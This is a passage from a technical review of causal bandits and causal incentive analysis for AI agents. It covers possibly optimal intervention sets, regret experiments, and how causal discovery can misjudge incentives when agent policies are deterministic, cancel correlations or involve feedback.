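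For A ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ B, the search accepts {A}, {B} and the empty set. If the variables are binary, five of the nine possible actions remain. The search accepts {A} because the graph could be A → Y → B, where the territory is Y alone. It accepts the empty set because A → Y may occur alongside a hidden common cause of A and Y, which puts A inside the territory. For example, A might copy a hidden bit, with Y = 1 whenever A matches that bit. Doing nothing would then give a reward of 1 every time, while setting A would give 0.5 on average.

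### What the authors corrected

This theory first appeared in a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues, and Park and Lee's revision withdraws or changes several of its claims.

The most important correction concerns the 2025 paper's graphical test for definitely minimal sets. The test checked for a conflict along a path joining the first edges of two variables' routes to Y. Park and Lee give a counterexample with five variables. X and Z are each adjacent to both A and B, A and B are adjacent to each other and to Y, and no other pairs are adjacent. All the edge marks are circles.

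The set {X, Z} passes the 2025 test, but no MAG in the class makes it minimal. Suppose X reaches Y through A, and Z reaches Y through B. Then X → A forces A → Z, since X and Z must not collide at A, and Z → B forces B → X for the same reason. These edges form the cycle X → A → Z → B → X. Swapping A and B gives another cycle, and sending both routes through the same variable creates a forbidden collider. Park and Lee now decide such cases by search and leave a direct graphical test to future work.

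Every set that is possibly optimal for the PAG is possibly optimal for some MAG in the class, but the converse can fail. This is a second correction to the 2025 paper, which claimed that the two conditions are equivalent. In the example where A copies a hidden bit, doing nothing is strictly better than setting A, and setting B does as well as doing nothing because B has no effect on Y. {B} is still a competitor for the whole class because B causes Y in other graphs. In every model, at least one of A and B has no effect on Y, so doing nothing can never beat both. Doing nothing is therefore possibly optimal for the MAG in the example but not for the PAG. The search finds sets that are possibly optimal for individual MAGs, which can be a larger collection than those possibly optimal for the PAG.

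Park and Lee also corrected the definition of the territory, which had wrongly allowed paths through variables that the agent had set. They revised the search algorithm to match and replaced all the published action counts and regret figures.

### How much the reduction helps

The new experiments use six binary models with fixed probabilities. In each model, an agent plays 50,000 rounds, choosing actions from one of three lists. The first list covers actions on the sets that the search accepts, the second covers actions on the definitely minimal sets, and the third covers actions on every possible set. Each cell gives the number of sets and then the number of actions on them.

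| Task | Variables | Possibly optimal in some MAG | Definitely minimal | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 / 11 | 7 / 17 | 16 / 81 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 / 89 | 30 / 195 | 32 / 243 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 / 54 | 120 / 1,593 | 512 / 19,683 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 / 11 | 12 / 41 | 32 / 243 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 / 81 | 32 / 189 | 128 / 2,187 |
| 6 | 8 | 37 / 211 | 70 / 627 | 128 / 2,187 |

Regret is the total expected reward the agent loses by not playing the best action in every round. Park and Lee tested two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, and averaged the regret over 100 runs. Each cell lists the average regret for Thompson sampling first, then for KL-UCB.

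| Task | Possibly optimal in some MAG | Definitely minimal | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 / 54 | 63 / 112 | 200 / 353 |
| 2 | 625 / 1,018 | 883 / 1,277 | 970 / 1,364 |
| 3 | 31 / 31 | 771 / 835 | 4,930 / 6,223 |
| 4 | 15 / 11 | 39 / 35 | 193 / 190 |
| 5 | 1,071 / 2,360 | 2,216 / 4,148 | 7,532 / 8,224 |
| 6 | 2,549 / 3,746 | 3,805 / 4,375 | 3,852 / 4,195 |

The shortest list gave the lowest average regret in all 12 comparisons. The gain was largest in task 3, where the search kept 54 of 19,683 actions and reduced regret by a factor of about 160 with Thompson sampling. KL-UCB begins by trying every action once, which took 39 per cent of its rounds with the full list. In task 2, the search kept more than half of the sets, and regret fell by only about a third.

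Shorter lists do not always help. In task 6, KL-UCB did slightly worse with the definitely minimal sets than with all sets, possibly because the full list contains many redundant actions that are as good as the best one, which makes a good action easier to find.

These figures show the benefit of knowing the correct PAG, because Park and Lee derived each PAG from the true graph instead of estimating it from data. Six hand-built models also cannot show how large the benefit would usually be.

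### Learning only part of the graph

Elahi and colleagues study an agent that starts with no graph or PAG and has to learn what it needs by experimenting. It first finds the ancestors of the reward and the arrows among them. It then looks for hidden common causes, lists the possibly optimal sets and runs a standard bandit algorithm on them.

The agent can provably ignore some hidden common causes. It must detect every one shared by the reward and an ancestor of the reward, because missing one would remove at least one possibly optimal set of variables from its list of sets to intervene on. If the best action intervened on that set, the agent would lose a fixed amount of reward in every later round, and its regret would grow linearly with time. It needs to detect other hidden common causes only if they change the list.

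In an example with variables V₁, V₂ and V₃, the possibly optimal sets to intervene on are the empty set, {V₁}, {V₂}, {V₃} and {V₁, V₂}. An analysis that missed the hidden cause shared by V₂ and the reward would omit {V₁} and {V₃} from this list. Missing the one shared by V₁ and V₂ would omit {V₃}, and missing the one shared by V₁ and V₃ would omit none.

To test for a hidden cause of two variables, the agent holds their other parents fixed and compares setting the first variable to a value with observing it at that value. If the second variable's distribution differs between the two cases, the variables share a hidden cause. The test needs many samples because some values rarely occur naturally. If the rarest value has a probability of 5 per cent, and the smallest effects to be detected are similar in both tasks, the sample bound is over 20 times as large as for finding ancestors. It therefore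 matters how many pairs the agent tests. With ten ancestors, it may have to test from 10 to 55 pairs.

The resulting regret is the sum of a part from learning the graph, which grows polynomially with the number of variables, and a part from finding the best action afterwards, which grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Total regret is therefore sublinear in the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The guarantee requires every causal effect and every hidden common cause to produce a difference above some minimum size. Lu and colleagues, who start from a CPDAG and rule out hidden causes, make a similar assumption about effects.

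In simulations on random graphs, partial discovery used fewer samples than finding every hidden cause, though its advantage shrank as hidden causes became more common. The regret simulations ran for around 100 million rounds, partly because they had to detect effects as small as 0.01. The paper reports setting the permitted failure rate δ to 0.99. Its theorem guarantees success with probability 1 − 2δ, which is negative at that setting, so the guarantee is empty. A useful guarantee would require a smaller δ and therefore more samples.

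Park and Lee's agent keeps every set that might be optimal in some MAG, so it doesn't have to learn the graph. Elahi and colleagues' agent uses experiments to learn the graph and may end up with a shorter list. Which is better depends on how many sets might be optimal given the PAG and how many resources the experiments require.

### How this relates to value of control

The path test for PAGs can also rule out value of control. If no possibly directed path leads from X to the utility, no graph in the class admits value of control on X. This also holds for the minimal reduction, since deleting arrows cannot create a path.

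When such a path exists, X can have value of control even if intervening on X is not possibly optimal. Value of control compares the agent's best result with and without control of X, whereas possible optimality compares interventions with one another. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → Y with no hidden causes, the graph admits value of control on both variables, but only {X₂} is possibly optimal because the agent can always do at least as well by setting X₂ as by setting X₁.

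The two questions also differ in what the controller can see. An agent that controls X can set it to any function of X's inputs, including hidden ones. In the example with the hidden bit L, an agent that controlled X₂ could always make it differ from L and earn a reward of 1. X₂ therefore has value of control in that model, even though setting it to either constant earns only 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

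Conditional interventions, which choose a variable's value after observing others, fall between the two. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can control one variable at a time and observe all of its ancestors, assuming no hidden common causes. If every directed path from W to the reward passes through X, the agent never needs to control W, since it can give X whatever value W would have produced. When the true graph is unknown, they suggest combining the lists of variables worth controlling from all candidate graphs, much as Park and Lee's search does.

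Finally, an incentive analyst can ask about the value of control for a variable nobody can set, such as a user's original opinions, but a bandit needs actions it can take. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines possibly optimal sets relative to the variables the agent can manipulate. Park and Lee show that these sets must be recomputed when some variables cannot be set, because crossing out the impossible options from the original list can miss a better one. In their example, the graph is X₁ → X₂ → Y, and X₁ and Y share a hidden cause. If the agent can set both X₁ and X₂, the possibly optimal choices are to set X₂ or do nothing. If it cannot set X₂, crossing out that option leaves only doing nothing, with an expected reward of about 0.44. Setting X₁, which becomes possibly optimal when X₂ cannot be set, would give 0.525.

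## When the data point to the wrong set of graphs

The results so far assume that the set of graphs estimated from the data includes the true one. This requires enough data, and it requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the true graph implies. An optimising agent can create extra independences, and then even a verdict shared by every graph in the estimated class may be wrong.

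### Same data, different adjacencies

In the appendix with the reversed-arrow example, Everitt and colleagues also compare two diagrams, one of which has an arrow that the other lacks. In both, the decision D is 0 or 1 and has no inputs, and X copies D. In the first diagram, utility is U = X + D, so the arrows are D → X, D → U and X → U. In the second, U = 2D, so it lacks the arrow X → U. Under every policy, X equals D and U equals 2D in both diagrams.

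The two diagrams are not Markov equivalent, because X and U are adjacent in only one of them. They produce the same data only because X copies D exactly. If X differed from D even 1 per cent of the time, enough data would show whether utility depends on X among cases with the same D.

Since D has no inputs and U has no children, each diagram is the only member of its restricted class. The first diagram admits value of control and an instrumental control incentive on X, and the second admits neither. If the first is correct, the agent chooses D = 1 and gets 2, but would get only 1 if X kept the value it has under D = 0. An analyst who chose the second diagram would list its whole class and wrongly conclude that X never has a control incentive.

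(Everitt and colleagues add that X has positive value of control in this particular model. That is true only if X can exceed 1, since otherwise D = 1 already gives X its best value.)

A search algorithm might find neither diagram. The PC algorithm, a widely used version of Verma and Pearl's procedure, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge when the pair is independent given some of their current neighbours. Here, each variable determines the other two, so PC deletes the first two edges it tests. It keeps the third because its two variables have no other neighbours left to condition on. The order of the variables determines which edge it keeps.

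Defenders of incentive analysis can again appeal to design knowledge. If U is a reward that software computes, a programmer can settle this example by checking whether the formula uses X. If U depends on how people react, someone has to vary X separately from D. Setting X to 0 while D is 1 gives a utility of 1 in the first diagram and 2 in the second.

### Policies without randomness

A deterministic policy always makes the same decision given the same observations. Conditional on those observations, D is constant and therefore independent of everything. The search can then separate D from each of its effects and delete every arrow out of D.

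*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes this problem with a chain of three variables, in which the first determines the second. For an agent, the chain would be H → D → U, where the observation H determines D. PC deletes the edge between D and U because they are independent given H, and the edge between H and U because they are independent given D. This leaves the utility U with no edges, although it depends on both H and D.

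When the estimated graph has no utility downstream of D, it admits no value of information, response incentive or instrumental control incentive on any variable. It can still admit value of control, but only for variables that appear to affect utility without going through D. In the earlier numerical example, the recommender's only optimal policy was to copy the user's profile, so its log would have this problem.

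Exploration fixes this problem by making D vary among users with the same profile, so that D's effects become visible. For example, the policy might set D equal to a binary profile for most users but choose it by a fair coin flip for the rest. The table assumes that changing D from 0 to 1 raises an outcome by one standard deviation of the outcome's variation from other sources. The last column gives the rough number of users needed for 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance.

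| Users given a random decision | Correlation of D and the outcome, given the profile | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 per cent | 0.03 | 7,900 |
| 2 per cent | 0.10 | 800 |
| All | 0.45 | 38 |

Calculating the value of information from a log already requires the policy to have tried every decision in every context, so this condition is not new.

Some methods try to detect deterministic relations instead. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), one early approach removes the deterministic variables from the model, which here would remove the decision. Other methods adapt the independence tests but can still identify the graph only up to an equivalence class.

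Designers know whether their policy was deterministic. If they also know that the posts affect what users watch, they can add that arrow by hand. They are less likely to know whether the posts affect opinions, and they cannot learn this from a log without exploration.

### Agents that hold a variable steady

Good control can also hide a cause from a search that has plenty of exploration. Suppose a heating system observes X, the amount by which the weather would move a room from its target temperature. It chooses a heating adjustment D, and the remaining gap is

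V = X + D + N,

where N is noise. Utility is −V², so the best policy is D = −X. Now add random exploration E, so that D = −X + E. Substituting this into the first equation gives

V = E + N.

The weather has disappeared from the formula. X causes V directly and through D, and the two effects cancel exactly. If X, E and N are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the correlations are:

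- −0.71 between X and D
- 0.5 between D and V
- 0 between X and V
- 0.58 between X and V, given D

X and V are the only independent pair, and they become dependent once D is known. This is the pattern of a collider, so PC returns X → D ← V. The room's temperature now looks like an input to the heating decision instead of a result of it. No other graph is Markov equivalent to this one, so listing the equivalence class would not reveal any uncertainty. Adding the known arrow V → U gives the following verdicts on X and V.

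| Incentive | True graph | Estimated graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X | none |
| Response incentive | X | none |
| Value of control | X, V | V |
| Instrumental control incentive | V | none |

Here the optimal policy produces an exact cancellation that would almost never happen with random parameters. A slightly worse policy, D = −0.9X + E, would leave a correlation of 0.07 between X and V, which would take about 1,600 observations to detect reliably.

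An experiment on the weather variable alone can fail too. If someone raises X by 5 while the system is running, D falls by 5 and V stays the same on average. The experimenter has to hold D fixed, or compare cases with the same D.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that the difficulty disappears when the analyst knows the causal order, because the analyst then only needs to test each variable against each earlier one, given all the other earlier ones. For the time order X, D, V, the analyst tests X and V given D, finds the correlation of 0.58 and keeps the edge between them. A search that also tested X and V without conditioning on anything would still delete that edge.

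This repair needs exploration as well. Without E, the weather determines D, so the analyst cannot separate their effects on the temperature.

If the designer adds the list of inputs only after the search, the list rules out V → D, and Meek's procedure returns failure. Reversing that arrow would give X → D → V, which wrongly makes the weather a non-requisite observation.

### Control systems that sense only the result

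Most controllers do not observe the disturbance they counteract. A thermostat senses the room's temperature, not the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that senses only the gap between a variable and its target, and changes its output at a rate proportional to that gap. That variable is the sum of the controller's output and an outside disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were as follows.

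| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, yet neither the disturbance nor the output correlates detectably with that variable.

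He calls these violations robust because neither small changes to the parameters nor more data remove them. Disturbances that change faster than the controller can respond produce a different pattern of correlations, but the data still violate faithfulness.

Kennaway argues that the faithfulness violation cannot be detected from the data, because the data from each of his control systems are faithful to some causal graph, though never to the true one. The same is true of the heating example. His systems also contain feedback loops, so methods that assume an acyclic graph do not apply to them anyway. The heating example has no loop, which shows that cancellation is a problem even without feedback.

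Kennaway makes an exception for artificial controllers with a known design and purpose. Someone who knows what a controller should hold steady can treat the remaining variation as a measure of its errors. If the purpose is unknown, he recommends disturbing a variable that ought to respond. If the variable stays constant despite a clear causal path from the disturbance, something may be controlling it, so a variable that barely moves can be a sign of an instrumental control incentive.

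### Weak dependences and wrong v-structures

Dependences that do not cancel exactly may still be too weak to detect in a finite sample. Uhler and colleagues generated random linear models with Gaussian noise, drawing the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1. They checked whether any dependence implied by the graph had a partial correlation below a threshold λ. The table shows the results for sparse graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable. The sample sizes use the approximation λ = 1/√n.

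| Threshold λ | Corresponding sample size | Models with at least one weaker dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90 per cent |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70 per cent |

A model counts towards these figures if it has even one weak dependence, which may have no bearing on the agent's incentives, so they do not mean that 90 per cent of edges would be wrong with 10,000 observations. PC needs only some of a model's dependences to be strong, but that weaker condition failed nearly as often. Making every arrow strong helped in sparse graphs but hardly at all in dense ones, where effects along different paths can still cancel.

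An error about a v-structure is especially harmful to incentive verdicts. In the earlier example, the recommender's only input is a profile X, and undirected edges connect X to political affiliation B and union membership C. If the correlation between X and each attribute is 0.3, the correlation between B and C is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

With 200 users, a standard test at 5 per cent significance would almost always detect the first two correlations, but would miss the third about three quarters of the time. When the test misses it, PC would record that B and C are independent without conditioning on X, and infer B → X ← C. The procedure for testing verdicts would then return "always" for a response incentive on both attributes, the one combination the true class rules out. Testing B and C again given X, as Verma and Pearl describe, would usually prevent this mistake.

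If X had other undirected edges, Meek's first rule would direct them all away from X. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives an example with a v-structure at each end of a line of variables. The rules direct every edge on the line away from whichever end they start from, so the two starting points give opposite directions. One misclassified collider could cause the whole conflict.

Such a conflict is at least visible to the analyst. So is another failure, described in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008), in which PC returns a graph that no acyclic graph can match without adding a v-structure. But some implementations hide the problem by resolving it according to the order of the variables. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) shows that this order can change both which edges PC keeps and their directions.

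*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) modifies PC to be more cautious, because the original can infer wrong v-structures even with unlimited data. Uhler and colleagues explain that the conservative version may leave an edge undirected when the data could determine its direction, but the arrows it draws are correct if neighbouring variables are dependent enough. For an incentive query, using this version replaces some wrong answers of "always" or "never" with "depends".

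### Recent measurements of orientation errors

One wrong arrow does not always lead to many others. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tested this by finding the first wrong arrow its procedure drew and comparing the final graphs with and without that arrow corrected. The two graphs had nearly the same numbers of correct and reversed arrows. The procedure is designed to limit the spread of errors, so the result does not carry over to PC.

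Search algorithms are still weak at determining the direction of edges. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) compared graphs from several structure-learning algorithms and found substantial disagreement about the direction of nearly 20 per cent of edges. Language models disagreed more than the algorithms about which edges exist, but less about their directions.

This suggests using language models mainly to determine the directions of edges. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that, in every network tested, a language model answered questions about an edge's direction more accurately than questions about whether the edge exists. In a medical network, for example, a model might reasonably guess that a kinked breathing tube affects blood flow through the lungs, although the network contains no such edge.

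*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) uses a language model to direct some edges before applying orientation rules, instead of starting from v-structures. The method's average F1 score on 13 benchmark datasets was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the next-best method. (F1 combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of true edges found.) Three of the datasets appeared after the model's training cutoff, so memorisation is less likely to explain the results on those three. In a separate test on one network, giving the orientation procedure a single correct arrow raised its F1 by 0.22.

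A wrong answer from the language model can spread in the same way. *CauTion* (2026) criticises an earlier method, LLM-MEC, which asks the model about one undirected edge at a time and applies Meek's rules after each answer. One wrong answer can then make the rules point several more arrows the wrong way.

These scores are only a rough guide to incentives. In the recommender with eight edges, reversing O → W, the arrow from opinion to watch time, leaves seven correct arrows and an F1 of 0.875. But the reversal removes both value of control and the instrumental control incentive on opinion. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) notes that there is no settled way to count wrong directions, and proposes counting the fewest edges that must be deleted from the estimated CPDAG to remove all its false claims.

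Designers can prevent many of these errors by specifying the arrows they know from the system's code, but a language model's answer about an arrow is not equivalent to that knowledge. The answer may be reliable on whether race affects schooling, but it is less so on the direction between a user's opinions and watch time, because either could plausibly affect the other.

### Feedback squeezed into one graph

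Both directions may also be correct. Opinions can affect what people watch today, which affects their opinions tomorrow:

O₁ → W₁ → O₂ → W₂

If the log contains one opinion (O) and one total watch time (W) per user, an acyclic graph can include O → W or W → O, but not both. The procedure for testing verdicts returns "depends" for a control incentive on opinion, but this uncertainty arises because the data merge different times.

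An experiment can make matters worse. Suppose watch time and opinions affect each other, and a team limits watch time and finds that opinions change. If the team assumes there are no cycles, it will choose W → O and rule out a control incentive on opinion. A second experiment, this time on opinions, would expose the mistake, because no acyclic graph of the two totals can be right if each variable responds to an intervention on the other.

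Feedback can also reverse arrows when a system has settled into equilibrium. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, discuss a bathtub with a constant inflow. The water level determines the pressure, which together with the drain's size determines the outflow. Enlarging the drain increases the outflow at first, but the level and pressure then fall until the outflow again equals the inflow.

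In data from many settled bathtubs, the size of the drain is therefore independent of the outflow. Their equilibrium equations show what PC would find:

1. Outflow and drain size are independent, but both are adjacent to pressure, so PC returns outflow → pressure ← drain size.
2. Meek's first rule then gives pressure → level.

While the water is still adjusting, influence runs the other way, from level to pressure to outflow. Blom and Mooij suggest that similar feedback could explain why some causal searches on protein data have reportedly reversed the expected arrows. They also note that PC remains valid for some systems with cycles, but its output must then be interpreted differently.

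The right graph for analyzing incentives depends on the period that utility covers. Suppose an agent chooses the size of the drain and wants a large outflow. If only the settled outflow counts, the agent cannot affect its utility, and there is no instrumental control incentive on pressure. If the water that leaves during the adjustment also counts, the agent gains by enlarging the drain, and there is such an incentive, but it could not be detected from settled data alone.

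Using separate nodes for each time solves these problems only if the measurements are frequent enough. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. If the voltage varies randomly and someone measures the voltage and current too rarely, the measurements look unrelated, even though the voltage completely determines the current.

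Designers know when the recommender chose each post and when its policy changed, so they can order those events, but they usually do not know how quickly opinions respond. Another limit, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. For example, if users gradually learn to distrust a recommender, the effect of posts on opinions could weaken or disappear, and a graph based on last year's log might admit an incentive that no longer exists.
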